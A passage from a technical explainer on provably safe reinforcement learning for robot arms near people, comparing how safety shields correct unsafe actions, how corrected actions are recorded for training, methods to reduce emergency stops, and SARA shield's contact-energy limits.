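In the example, the arm moves 4 centimetres. Projection changes the policy's action as little as possible, but the computer has to describe the edge of the verified set with constraints and solve an optimisation problem while the robot is moving.

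*Action masking* removes the unsafe actions before the policy chooses. With a finite list of actions, the program sets the probability of every unverified action to zero and scales up the others:

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_\varphi(s)}\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

If the policy assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to movements of 2, 4 and 10 centimetres, the mask removes the 10-centimetre movement and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.25 and 0.75. The program has to check every action, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of actions.

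A joint that can turn by any amount has infinitely many actions, and the program can't check them one by one. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no masking method for this case and devised one that squeezes the full range of actions into the verified range:

$$\tilde a=(a-a_{\min})\,\frac{a^{\varphi}_{\max}-a^{\varphi}_{\min}}{a_{\max}-a_{\min}}+a^{\varphi}_{\min}$$

Both ranges must be boxes with the same centre. In the example the full range is centred on 0, so the largest usable box inside the verified set runs from −4 to 4. A request for 10 centimetres becomes 4, and a request for 5 becomes 2. The arm can retreat by only 4 centimetres at a time, even though the shield could verify a retreat of 10.

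The methods also change which actions the arm tries during training. Suppose the policy's requested movements are normally distributed with a mean of 6 centimetres and a standard deviation of 2, and the verified limit is 4. Projection would make the arm move exactly 4 centimetres in 84% of cases, so it would rarely try shorter movements. Failsafe replacement would make it brake just as often. Random replacement picks corrected actions uniformly at random from the verified set, which helps exploration but makes it harder for the arm to use what it has learned. Masking keeps the same exploration strategy but applies it to a smaller range of actions.

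### Why a projection may not finish in time

How hard a projection is to compute depends on the shape of the verified set. Minimising the squared distance under linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers can handle in a time that grows moderately with its size. Methods based on control barrier functions often produce quadratic programs.

The verified set for an arm near a person seldom has a simple shape. Its edges are curved because positions in space depend on the sines and cosines of the joint angles. The set can also split into separate pieces, for example when the arm can pass the person on the left or right but can't go straight ahead. A solver that improves its answer step by step may then get stuck at a poor solution or find none. One method in the survey poses the projection as a *mixed-integer* problem, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each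 yes-or-no choice can double the number of cases, so ten choices give up to 1,024. The solver may rule out most of these quickly, but a hard guarantee must cover the slowest case, and the 2022 shield had 4 milliseconds per check.

When projection corrects an action, the new action normally lies on the edge of the verified set, where a tiny rounding error can put it outside. Krasowski and colleagues found that this sometimes caused their solver to report that no solution existed. They also found that an action on the edge often left few verified actions for the next step, so correcting several unsafe actions in a row quickly shrank the set.

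The usual remedy is to keep a replacement action ready. Krasowski and colleagues reused an earlier solution or switched to a failsafe controller. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which trains robot policies for competitive games, limits the search to a fixed number of steps and uses a fallback policy if the search finds no acceptable action. A projection with a deadline therefore still needs action replacement as a backup.

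### Recording a corrected action

A learning program stores its experience as tuples of state, action, next state and reward. After a correction, the next state $s'$ and the reward $r$ come from the executed action $a^{\varphi}$, but the designer can still choose which action to record and whether to subtract a penalty. The table gives the four options that Krasowski and colleagues describe and the values they produce in the toy example with a 3-point penalty.

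| Record | What the program stores | Value learned for "10 cm" under projection | Value learned for "10 cm" under braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | $(s,\,a,\,s',\,r)$ | 4 | 0 |
| Adaption penalty | $(s,\,a,\,s',\,r-3)$ | 1 | −3 |
| Safe action | $(s,\,a^{\varphi},\,s',\,r)$ | nothing recorded | nothing recorded |
| Both | the adaption-penalty and safe-action tuples | 1 | −3 |

A request for 4 centimetres is safe and earns 4 points. With naive records, a request for 10 centimetres also earns 4 points under projection, so training does not discourage it. Under braking, it earns nothing, so the policy can learn to request 4 centimetres instead. The penalty makes the unsafe request score lower than the safe one under both projection and braking.

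The safe-action record is accurate, since the arm did move 4 centimetres and earn 4 points, but it omits the original request for 10 centimetres. A network that has seen 2 centimetres earn 2 points and 4 centimetres earn 4 may well estimate that 10 would earn 10, and the policy then keeps selecting it. Storing both tuples avoids this, because the program learns the value of the executed movement and also that the original request was bad.

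The naive record may look like a mistake, but it is correct if one regards the shield as part of the environment. Let $T(s,a,s')$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. With action replacement, the policy learns in a changed environment:

$$T_\varphi(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if }\varphi(s,a)=1\\ T_r(s,s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $T_r$ describes the outcome of the replacement. It does not depend on $a$, so all unsafe requests have the same consequences, and the policy can't learn from them that 5 centimetres is nearer to a safe action than 10.

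Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a learning algorithm that converges in an ordinary environment of this kind also converges when a shield is added, if the shield corrects actions by a fixed rule. The policy also has to observe whatever the rule depends on. The 2022 experiments probably did not fully meet this condition, because the network received the positions of the person's head and wrists while the shield checked the whole body. The same observation could therefore lead to braking on one occasion and not on another.

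### On-policy and off-policy algorithms

Whether the program may write down the executed action depends on the algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from actions that the current policy has just chosen. It typically follows the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\Psi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\Psi$ measures, for example, how much better than average the action turned out. The formula assumes that $a$ came from the policy $\pi$.

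Suppose the policy picks from a list of movements, requesting 10 centimetres nine times in ten and 4 centimetres once in ten. The shield rejects the 10-centimetre requests and brakes instead. The average reward is 0.4 and braking earns 0, so braking is 0.4 below average. With naive records, the update lowers the policy's score for 10 centimetres and raises its score for 4. With safe-action records, the update still raises the score for 4 centimetres, but it lowers the score for standing still, which the policy hardly ever requests, and leaves the score for 10 centimetres unchanged, even though that request caused the braking.

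*Off-policy* algorithms, such as the soft actor-critic used in 2022, can learn from actions that another controller chose. Safe-action records are therefore sound for them, though these records still lack information about unsafe requests. Naive and adaption-penalty records are sound for both on-policy and off-policy algorithms. Storing both tuples suits only off-policy algorithms, because one tuple contains an action that the current policy did not choose.

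However, a penalty changes the goal of training. If the penalty is too large, the policy may avoid useful movements near the edge of the verified set. Krasowski and colleagues also warn that a penalty can fail altogether if the policy learns an unintended way to collect reward.

Koenighofer and colleagues recommend assigning the reward to the action the shield chose. This suits off-policy learning, but the benchmark results below suggest it can seriously impair learning with an on-policy algorithm.

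### Why the size of the penalty should vary

A fixed penalty marks a request as unsafe but does not show the policy which way to change it. In the example, requests for 6 and 10 centimetres both earn 1 point under projection. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call the underlying problem *action aliasing*, where many unsafe actions lead to the same safe action and the same reward.

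They compare two ways of building a projection into the training. In one, the shield counts as part of the environment, as above. In the other, it is the last layer of the policy, and the program calculates how a change in the request would alter the executed action. For a policy without randomness, the gradient is then

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(s)\;\frac{\partial a^{\varphi}}{\partial a}\;\nabla_{a^{\varphi}}q(s,a^{\varphi})\right]$$

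where $q$ is the critic's estimate of the reward to come. Above 4 centimetres, a larger request doesn't alter the executed movement at all, so the middle factor is 0 and the whole product vanishes. The policy stays at 10 however good or bad the outcome. With several joints, only the part of the gradient that points straight across the edge disappears, and the policy can still learn to move along it.

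If the shield is part of the environment, the critic has to learn from data that all requests above 4 have the same value. Its estimates for these requests are rarely exactly equal, which may be why the policy can still change slightly. Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that aliasing did more harm when the shield was part of the policy.

A common remedy is a penalty in proportion to the correction:

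$$r^{*}=r-c\,\lVert a-a^{\varphi}\rVert$$

With $c=0.5$, a request for 10 centimetres earns 1 point, one for 6 earns 3, and one for 4 earns the full 4. The score now rises as requests get closer to the safe action, so the policy can learn which way to adjust them. Earlier experiments cited by Markgraf and colleagues, including some on real drones, found that proportional penalties often worked better than fixed ones or none. With a comparable remedy, making the shield part of the policy worked as well as or better than the alternative in a range of tasks. Markgraf and colleagues' theory assumes a verified set without gaps or dents, so it does not cover an arm that must choose whether to pass a person on the left or the right.

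*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims that training needs no penalty or knowledge of the shield in the long run. It presents a proof that a policy trained behind a shield eventually performs as well as the best policy that respects the safety condition, provided the shield prevents every violation and otherwise restricts the policy as little as possible.

An arm's shield doesn't meet the second requirement, because it overestimates the reachable sets and so rejects some harmless movements. The policy can at best become optimal among the movements the shield allows. The result also applies to unlimited training, and a penalty may still make a finite training run much shorter.

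### The benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues tested the methods on two simulated tasks. In one, a motor had to balance a pendulum upright. In the other, a drone confined to a vertical plane had to hover at a set point despite random disturbances. The pendulum's state has two variables and the drone's has six. For each task, they computed a set of safe states in advance and used it for all the methods, so that differences in the results would come from how each method corrected unsafe actions and not from the safety check.

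They used three off-policy algorithms (TD3, soft actor-critic and DQN) and two versions of the on-policy algorithm *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), one that chose from a continuous range of actions and one that chose from a list. They trained every combination ten times with different random seeds, for 60,000 steps on the pendulum and 200,000 on the drone, and then ran 30 test episodes.

No policy with a safety mechanism violated the condition in either task. On the drone, three of the algorithms trained without such a mechanism had average violation rates of 0.94 to 0.96, while PPO with a list of actions had no violations. The methods differed more clearly on the drone than on the pendulum, so the next table gives the drone results. It lists the average test reward, where values closer to zero are better, and then the share of steps in which the mechanism changed the action. Replacement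 here means drawing a random action from the verified set.

| Algorithm | Replacement, naive | Replacement, penalty | Projection, naive | Projection, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 / 23% | −0.28 / 10% | −0.31 / 47% | −0.33 / 44% |
| PPO, list | −0.13 / 2% | −0.11 / 0% | −0.34 / 46% | −0.24 / 2% |
| TD3 | −0.19 / 12% | −0.21 / 13% | −0.25 / 26% | −0.22 / 26% |
| Soft actor-critic | −0.15 / 5% | −0.15 / 5% | −0.20 / 52% | −0.19 / 49% |

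Replacement performed best on average and needed far fewer corrections than projection. Aliasing may explain part of this, since a random substitute is usually worse than the best safe action, so training pushes the policy to change the action it proposes. However, projection did better than replacement for continuous PPO with naive records. Masking gave the best result of all for TD3, at −0.16, but one of the worst for continuous PPO, at −0.43. Many of the PPO averages have standard deviations of about 0.1, as large as some of the differences.

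PPO performed worse when the training data recorded the safe action that was executed instead of the one PPO had proposed. With a list of actions and random replacement, this change lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised the share of corrected steps from 2% to 82%. The same change slightly improved the reward of the off-policy algorithm TD3, from −0.19 to −0.18, and reduced its corrections from 12% to 7%, and both results agree with the theory.

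The results with a failsafe controller are more relevant to arms because braking is this type of replacement. A fixed penalty reduced the share of corrected steps from 41% to 1% for PPO with a list, from 27% to 8% for continuous PPO, and from 17% to 4% for soft actor-critic. The share stayed at 5% for TD3. Rewards improved in three of the four cases but fell from −0.27 to −0.31 for continuous PPO.

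These are small control problems without people, and the ranking may not transfer to an arm. In both tasks, staying safe and doing the task mostly require staying near a balanced state. When a person stands between an arm and its target, the two goals conflict directly, so the shield has to correct the arm just when it is making progress. The best-performing replacement also drew random actions from a fully known verified set. Nobody has such a set ready for a six-jointed arm near a moving person, and random jerks would be unpleasant to work beside even if each one were safe.

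Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results are likely to carry over to more complicated systems because engineers often reduce such systems to a simpler model with an added disturbance. This is a good reason to expect the safety check to carry over, but weaker evidence about which correction helps a policy learn. They call for comparisons on more complex tasks. Only three of the 47 works in their survey controlled robot arms, and of these, one corrected unsafe actions by replacement and two by projection.

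### Taking the shield away

A shield takes computing time and can be stricter than necessary, so engineers might want to remove it after training, but doing so can be dangerous. In the toy example, a policy trained with projection and naive records treats requests for 4 and 10 centimetres as equally good. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but without it, a request for 10 centimetres sends the arm into the person's hand.

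In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026), three simulated agents had to reach their goals without hitting one another or four obstacles. A soft actor-critic policy trained behind a safety filter (another name for a shield) collided in 98.3% of episodes once the filter was removed. The paper attributes these collisions to action aliasing. An algorithm that stays closer to the actions in its training data collided in 8.0% of episodes.

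The paper's remedy is an extra training step in which the policy learns to imitate a controller whose actions the filter has already corrected. Policies trained this way didn't collide in their training setting, which had three agents. With 16 agents, they collided in 2% to 13% of episodes.

The best-known evidence for removing the shield comes from Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. They trained agents in six grid worlds where the agents saw only part of their surroundings and had to avoid hazards such as moving robots. After 1,000 episodes they switched the shield off, either at once or gradually, by lowering the probability of applying it. They report in the abstract that agents remain safe after learning with a shield.

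Across the six worlds, Carr and colleagues counted an average of 1,023 violations in 5,000 episodes after training without a shield, 502 after switching the shield off suddenly, 5 after removing it gradually, and none with it still on. Gradual removal was clearly much better than sudden removal, but they acknowledge that it does not prevent violations completely. An arm that repeats a 20-second task through an eight-hour shift completes 1,440 episodes, so at the gradual-removal rate of one violation per 1,000 episodes, it would violate its safety condition once or twice a day.

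Even zero violations would not have guaranteed safety, because the count would have covered only the episodes tested. The agents also made mistakes during training, committing 27 violations on average as the shield was gradually removed, and the method works partly because they could learn from the penalties. Such mistakes are acceptable in a grid world but not when a robot arm is beside a person. Carr and colleagues mainly have in mind shields that are too strict, where entering a forbidden state is unfortunate but not dangerous.

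More recent methods tend to keep the filter and train the policy to work well with it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a task policy with PPO through a filter and adds no safety term to the reward, so the policy adapts to corrections only through their effect on its success. But the filter is a network that also keeps learning during training, so the convergence argument for a fixed shield doesn't apply directly. A learned filter also doesn't give a hard guarantee by itself.

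*Turning Safety into Competence* also uses a learned filter, but keeps the same one during training and deployment, so the policy can learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections. This gives engineers a reason to settle the assumptions behind a robot arm's shield before training. If they later raise the assumed speed of a person's hand from 2 to 3 metres per second, the proof still covers every action the policy might choose. But because the policy learned under the old limits, it may keep choosing movements that the new shield rejects, and the arm could spend much of its time braking.

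## Training near simulated people with fewer emergency stops

Braking protects people, but the 2022 shield brakes with up to five times the deceleration of normal motion, which strains the hardware and can startle someone standing beside the arm. Braking also takes time, because a joint turning at 1 rad/s can stop in an eighth of a second but needs about 0.63 seconds to regain that speed within the gentler limits of normal motion.

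In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) looked for ways to make these stops rarer without giving up the guarantee. They counted an *intervention* each time the shield executed the failsafe trajectory instead of the policy's action.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

An obvious way to reduce interventions is to subtract points for each one. Thumm and colleagues tried this in Safety Gym, OpenAI's collection of simulated tasks for research on safe learning. A small round robot had to drive to the correct button out of several while avoiding moving obstacles. They trained its policy using PPO with a shield in place. A penalty of 0.01 points did not change how often the shield intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the robot learned to prioritize avoiding interventions over everything else and did much worse at the task.

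For example, suppose that pressing a button earns 1 point and the shield intervenes 20 times on a typical trip there. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention takes away 0.2 points, so the trip is still worth making. A penalty of 0.1 takes away 2 points, so the robot scores better by staying away from the buttons. A penalty that works may lie in between, but the right value depends on how crowded the route is and how far training has progressed. Early in training, the robot triggers the shield often and seldom reaches a button, so a penalty that suits a skilled policy could make a new one avoid the buttons altogether.

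The evidence against fixed penalties comes only from this driving task, and Thumm and colleagues did not report the same test on an arm. A fixed penalty worked better on Krasowski and colleagues' simulated drone, but the drone did not have to pass obstacles to score. An arm that shares a table with a person is probably more like the driving robot than the drone.

### Checking the whole action before it starts

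Both of the remedies that Thumm and colleagues propose add a second, longer check. The shield verifies one short step of intended motion followed by braking. The new check runs once, before the action starts, and covers the whole action followed by braking:

$$\chi_S=\begin{cases}\text{intended motion}, & t_0\le t\le t_1\\ \text{braking}, & t_1\le t\le t_S\end{cases}\qquad
\chi_V=\begin{cases}\text{intended motion}, & t_0\le t\le t_L\\ \text{braking}, & t_L\le t\le t_V\end{cases}$$

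Here $L$ is the number of shield steps in one action, 50 in the 2022 experiments. An action can pass the shield's check at the start and fail it a tenth of a second later, when the arm is closer to the person and has to brake. The longer check detects this while the program can still choose a different action.

This makes the longer check much stricter. With the 2022 timings and a joint turning at 1 rad/s, the shield must allow for a hand moving 0.26 metres before the arm stops, while the longer check must allow for 0.65 metres. The longer check therefore rejects more harmless movements, but a rejection is usually less disruptive because the arm may get another movement instead of an emergency stop.

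Safety does not depend on the longer check, because the shield still runs underneath it and its proof holds for any action, including a substitute. The program can therefore search for substitutes with random guesses or a solver that sometimes fails. A projection that had to guarantee safety by itself could not use either method.

The shield may still intervene during an action that passed the longer check, because it must also verify that the arm could brake safely partway through. Suppose the arm is moving away from a person. The whole action may pass because the arm will be gone before a hand could arrive. But if the arm braked halfway, it might still be moving, though slowly, when the hand could reach it.

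### Replacing or shortening the action

In *proactive replacement*, the program picks another action at random from the arm's possible actions and runs the longer check on it. It repeats this up to $M$ times and executes the first action that passes. If none passes, it executes a neutral action, such as a displacement of zero, to keep the arm where it is. This still stops the arm, but more gently if the shield doesn't have to intervene.

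Random guessing works well only if a fair share of the possible actions is acceptable. If a fraction $q$ of them would pass, the chance that all $M$ guesses fail is

$$(1-q)^M$$

The chance that all ten guesses fail is about 3% when $q=0.3$ and 60% when $q=0.05$. The program would therefore usually end up with the neutral action when few actions are safe.

*Proactive projection* keeps the direction of the policy's action and shortens the movement. The program first enlarges the region that the person could occupy by the radius of the robot part, so that it can treat the part as a line or a point. For a single point such as the arm's tip, it then draws a straight line from the current position $p_0$ to the position $p_V$ where the longer trajectory would end, and finds the longest stretch that stays clear of the enlarged region $\mathcal{O}_{\exp}$:

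$$\max\ \alpha\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0<\alpha<1,\quad p_0+\beta\,(p_V-p_0)\notin\mathcal{O}_{\exp}\ \text{ for all }\beta\in[0,\alpha]$$

If the trajectory would end 20 centimetres away and the enlarged region begins after 12 centimetres, $\alpha$ is about 0.6. The planner then aims for a point 12 centimetres away. Because the real path may differ from the straight line, the program also runs the longer check on the new trajectory. If the trajectory fails, the program reduces $\alpha$ and tries again, up to $M$ times, before it uses the neutral action.

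Sometimes the arm's tip is already inside the enlarged region, for instance because a person has reached towards it. There is then no free stretch to find, so the program looks for the nearest point outside:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \lVert\tilde p\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_0+\tilde p\notin\mathcal{O}_{\exp}$$

This problem is non-convex because the free space around an obstacle has a hole, so the solver solves a series of simpler approximations. As a result, the arm can back away from an approaching hand, whereas the 2022 shield could only slow the arm along its planned path.

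### Fewer interventions on the arm

Thumm and colleagues tested both remedies on a simulated six-joint arm that had to move its tip to a target beside a person. The person followed recorded movements from a randomised starting position. They trained the arm for one million actions, with up to 400 per episode, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

With the shield alone, the policy performed well but triggered an intervention in about 2.5% of its actions, down from a peak of 7.5% early in training. Adding either replacement or projection cut this to about 0.25%. At five actions per second, the frequency used in 2022, that is one intervention every 80 seconds instead of every 8. Projection reduced the reward slightly, while replacement did not reduce it.

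They compared these results with constrained reinforcement learning, using interventions as the cost. The algorithm, *PID-Lagrangian*, amounts to a penalty that adjusts itself. It subtracts $\lambda$ points per intervention and updates $\lambda$ much as a thermostat regulates heat:

$$\lambda=\Big[K_P\,e+K_I\!\int e\,dt+K_D\,\dot e\Big]_+,\qquad e=J_C-d$$

Here $e$ is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds its limit. The three constants $K$ set how strongly $\lambda$ responds to the current excess, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The brackets keep $\lambda$ from becoming negative. Even after an extensive search for good settings, this method produced no policy that both performed well and was rarely interrupted.

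Thumm and colleagues attribute the failure to the complexity of the task, but the policy's limited input may also have contributed. It observed four numbers: the three components of the distance from the tip to the target, and the distance from the tip to the person's head. It had no information about where the hands were, or even which side of the arm the head was on, so it could learn to keep its distance from a head but not to go around a hand. The two remedies had access to the full reachable sets that the shield computes, which gave them an advantage beyond their method of choosing actions. A constrained policy that also observed the hands might have done better.

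The intervention rate also excludes the times when the longer check rejects the policy's action and something else controls the arm. Thumm and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The policy may have learned to keep clear of the person, or it may have kept choosing bad movements that the longer check blocked. In the second case, interventions would probably return to their old level if the check were removed.

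### Why replacement worked less well in Safety Gym

The two remedies ranked differently in Safety Gym, where Thumm and colleagues used two tasks, driving to a target area and driving to a button, each at two levels of difficulty. They trained for two million actions with ten seeds. Projection greatly reduced interventions in every version and earned only slightly less reward than the shield alone. Replacement reduced them less, because the program often found no acceptable substitute among its random guesses.

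The geometry probably explains why guessing worked better on the arm. The arm's tip can move in three dimensions and has only one person to avoid, so many random movements lead away from that person. The driving robot is confined to a floor with several obstacles, and each action fixes its acceleration and turning rate for the whole step. So $q$ in the formula above is likely to be larger for the arm, though it could shrink if the arm worked in a narrow cell or between two people.

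The shield prevented all collisions in these tasks, but it did not prevent the robot from touching wrong buttons. Thumm and colleagues had to leave the buttons out of the shield, which relies on the assumption that a stopped robot is safe. A button can change from correct to incorrect at the moment of contact, so a robot that has stopped on one can commit a violation without moving. PID-Lagrangian reduced these mistakes considerably, so it may still be useful for rules whose violation hurts nobody, alongside a shield for the rules that protect people. The shield also received the obstacles' exact positions, while the policy had to rely on simulated distance sensors, in which one obstacle can hide another.

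Neither remedy added much computing time on the arm, although replacement was occasionally slow when all its guesses failed. Thumm and colleagues also tested the trained policies on a real six-joint arm. They report that the two remedies let the arm move away from the person, with smoother motion and fewer interventions. Their evidence is a supplementary video. They don't report the number of trials or participants, or the intervention rates, for the real arm, so the tenfold reduction comes from simulation.

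### A benchmark with people in it

Reaching for a point is about the simplest thing an arm can do beside a person. Thumm and colleagues built *Human-Robot Gym*, the collection of eight simulated tasks mentioned earlier, to find out whether shielded policies could learn more useful work. They trained policies on six of the tasks: reaching, picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, lifting an object together with a person, handing an object to a person, taking one from a person, and stacking objects together. The paper gives no training results for the other two, object inspection and hammering.

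Other simulators had left out either realistic movement or safety. AssistiveGym and RCareWorld simulate care tasks in which the person mostly keeps still. In HandoverSim, a recorded hand picks up an object, holds it out and then freezes. Real people can take part in some simulators through virtual reality, but learning from scratch takes too long for that. Three million actions of 200 milliseconds each would take a volunteer almost 170 hours.

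Thumm and colleagues therefore recorded people with a motion-tracking system while they performed the actual tasks, with the objects in the scene. There are between 8 and 15 recordings per task. Each episode uses one of them at random and slightly changes the person's starting position and orientation. When the person has to wait for the robot, the simulation plays the recording back and forth, as described earlier, using the replay time

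$$t_A=t_I+\sum_{i=1}^{D}v_i\sin\big((t-t_I)\,\omega_i\big)$$

where $t_I$ is the moment at which the waiting begins. The strengths $v_i$ and frequencies $\omega_i$ of the sine waves change from episode to episode, so a policy can't learn a fixed rhythm.

The benchmark includes two safety mechanisms. Before an action starts, a program replaces it if the arm would hit the table or itself. During the action, a version of the 2022 shield protects the person. It stops the arm before contact in six of the eight tasks. In the other two, which are handovers, it uses the 5-millimetre-per-second mode, but only when contact is possible.

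At this speed, the arm needs ten seconds to move 5 centimetres, and a person holding out a cup may well move their hand farther than that in the meantime.

### Rewards for imitating an expert

In most of the eight tasks, the policy earns a reward only when it succeeds. In the handovers and in stacking, the reward is also delayed, as it would be if a person took a moment to confirm that they had the object. An arm that moves at random rarely grasps an object, carries it to someone and releases it at the right time, so it gets little feedback to learn from.

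For each task, Thumm and colleagues wrote an *expert*, a controller that follows simple rules. They compared four ways of training with soft actor-critic. The baseline used no expert knowledge. In *reference state initialization*, each episode started at a random point in one of the expert's attempts, so the arm might begin with the object already in its gripper. A third version used the same starting points and added a small reward for staying close to the states in the expert's attempt.

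The fourth version rewarded the policy for choosing actions like the expert's. At every step the program asked the expert what it would do in the current state, executed the policy's action anyway, and computed the reward

$$\bar r=(1-\varsigma)\,r+\varsigma\,2^{-\kappa\lVert a-\bar a\rVert}$$

where $a$ is the policy's action and $\bar a$ the expert's. The imitation term is 1 if the two actions are identical, and it halves every time the difference grows by $1/\kappa$. Because the weight $\varsigma$ is small, the policy can still depart from the expert where that earns more of the task's own reward $r$.

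The method worked best in picking and placing, where the policy succeeded in nearly 100% of attempts and did better than its expert. Thumm and colleagues plot the other success rates as curves without stating numbers. In the tasks with sparse rewards, imitating the expert's actions always worked at least as well as imitating its states. Rewarding the policy for staying near the expert's states did not significantly improve on only starting episodes from them, so much of the benefit seems to come from starting closer to success.

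The expert did not help in reaching and lifting. The policy already received a reward for progress at every step, and the extra reward probably provided much the same information.

A practical drawback of imitating actions is that it requires an expert that can supply an action for any state the arm gets into. A controller written in code can do this millions of times, but a person who has recorded a few demonstrations can't. Engineers who could write a good controller for a difficult handover would also have less need of a learned one.

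### The tasks the arm could not learn

The results ranged from nearly complete success to failure. The table lists them alongside the tasks' difficulty ratings, which Thumm and colleagues assigned and describe as subjective.

| Task | Handling the object | Human movement | Reward | Recordings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | easy | easy | every step | 12 | solved |
| Pick and place | medium | easy | on success | 12 | solved |
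| Lifting together | medium | medium | every step | 9 | partly solved |
| Robot hands object to person | medium | hard | on success, delayed | 15 | partly solved |
| Person hands object to robot | hard | hard | on success, delayed | 11 | not solved |
| Stacking together | hard | hard | on success, delayed | 8 | not solved |

Thumm and colleagues conclude that the arm failed mainly because of difficult handling and complicated human movement. The table supports the first reason more clearly. Both tasks that the arm failed to learn are rated hard for handling, while it made some progress at handing over an object even though the human movement there was also hard. Stacking is also the only task rated hard for length. Six tasks are too few to separate these causes reliably.

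The shield may have made it harder to take an object from a person. The gripper has to close around an object in a moving hand, but the shield limits the arm to 5 millimetres per second near the hand, so a policy could choose the right movement and still arrive too late. Thumm and colleagues present no runs of these tasks without the shield or at a higher contact speed, so it is unclear how much of the failure is due to learning and how much to the safety mode.

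The overfitting test, in which the policy did almost as well with unseen recordings, covered only lifting. Lifting was a sensible choice because the robot's success depends heavily on what the person does. However, all nine recordings show the same task, and the policy was rewarded at every step. The result may not hold for handovers, where people's movements are harder to deal with and the reward comes late.

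Thumm and colleagues argue that the benchmark is useful in practice because a policy trained in it has already worked on a real robot. They cite the 2023 study of interventions, so their evidence is the same reaching task and the same video. That doesn't show whether a policy trained in the simulated lifting or handover tasks would work with a real person.

A later study that used the benchmark does not settle that question either. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) tested policies learned from demonstrations in the simulator, but it used three object-handling tasks from another benchmark and replaced the recorded person with a moving sphere.

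## Allowing contact within injury limits: SARA shield

The 2022 shield stops the arm before any contact, and the handover mode in *Human-Robot Gym* allows contact only at 5 millimetres per second. In the 2024 paper *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues replaced both rules with a limit on energy. Their system, SARA shield, lets a moving arm touch a person as long as the link that makes contact carries too little kinetic energy to hurt the body part it touches. (The name is short for "safe autonomous human-robot collaboration through reachability analysis", and the shield uses the SaRA tool from 2022 to compute where a person could be.)

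Liu and Althoff's earlier method, in *Online Verification of Impact-Force-Limiting Control for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, verified contact forces while the robot was running. It used a collision model fitted to real impacts to predict the range of forces that could follow from each plan, and it kept a failsafe manoeuvre ready. They demonstrated it for a human hand and the tip of the robot arm. SARA shield covers the hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest and face, accounts for sharp tools, and has separate limits for body parts that the robot could trap.

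### What the shield checks

SARA shield keeps the failsafe trajectories and the induction proof of the 2022 shield and changes only the check. It divides the trajectory into short time intervals. In each interval, for every link $i$ of the arm and every body part $j$, one of three things must hold:

$$\text{no contact}\ \ \lor\ \ \big(\text{no clamping}\land T_i<T^{\text{free}}_{ij}\big)\ \ \lor\ \ \big(\text{clamping possible}\land T_i<T^{\text{clamp}}_{ij}\big)$$

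$T_i$ is the link's kinetic energy. The limit $T^{\text{free}}_{ij}$ applies to *unconstrained contact*, in which the body part can move away, and $T^{\text{clamp}}_{ij}$ applies to *constrained contact*, in which it can't.

Suppose the arm is descending towards a table where a person is working. High above the table it may move fast, because it can't reach the person. Lower down it could bump the person's hand, so its energy must stay below the first limit. Just above the table it could press the hand against the surface, so the second limit applies. If the arm's energy exceeds the applicable limit in any interval, the whole trajectory fails, even if the energy drops below the limit a moment later.

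The proof assumes that people approach the robot at no more than 1.6 metres per second, whereas the 2022 shield allowed for up to 2. It requires bounds on the errors in measuring the person and following the planned trajectory, and a map of every large object that could trap someone, such as the table and the walls. The proof also assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a painful contact, so the person and the arm never approach each other faster than the arm is moving. The energy check needs this last assumption because it counts only the arm's motion.

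### Ruling out clamping

An arm can trap a hand against a fixed object or between two of its own links. The simplest way to rule out the first case is to show that the hand can't reach the object before the trajectory ends. The second case is impossible if the hand can't reach both links. But someone working at a table nearly always has their hands close to it, so these tests alone would fail to rule out clamping most of the time. Thumm and colleagues therefore added three more ways to do so.

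The first compares the gap between the link and the table with the thickness of the body part. If the gap always stays wider, the arm can't trap that body part. The shield uses 95th-percentile thicknesses from a German standard on body measurements. Thumm and colleagues assume that someone tells the system when an unusually large person is working beside the robot.

The arm also can't press a hand against a surface if the whole link is moving away from that surface. It isn't enough to check the nearest point, because a link can rise at one end while the other end swings down. If $n$ is a vector of length 1 that points straight out of the surface, every point on the link moves away when

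$$n^{\top}\dot p_1-(r+\ell)\,\lVert n\times\omega\rVert>0$$

Here $\dot p_1$ is the velocity of one end of the capsule around the link, $r$ and $\ell$ are the capsule's radius and length, and $\omega$ is its angular velocity. For example, suppose the capsule is 0.4 metres long with a radius of 0.05 metres, and that end rises from the table at 0.3 metres per second. If the link tilts at 0.5 radians per second, the left side is 0.3 − 0.225 = 0.075, so no point on the link can be moving down. If it tilts at 1 radian per second, the left side is −0.15, and the shield must treat clamping as possible.

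This formula describes a single instant, but the shield has to cover a whole interval, so Thumm and colleagues start from the speed in the middle of the interval and allow for errors, acceleration and jerk. The acceleration term appears to have a sign error. It is correct when the link is slowing down, but when the link is speeding up, its speed at the start of the interval is lower than the bound. For a link that accelerates away from the table at 7 m/s² without rotating, and an interval of 4 milliseconds, the discrepancy is about 0.03 metres per second. Subtracting the size of the acceleration in every case would fix the error, which is probably harmless in practice, but the theorem as printed doesn't quite prove what the shield requires.

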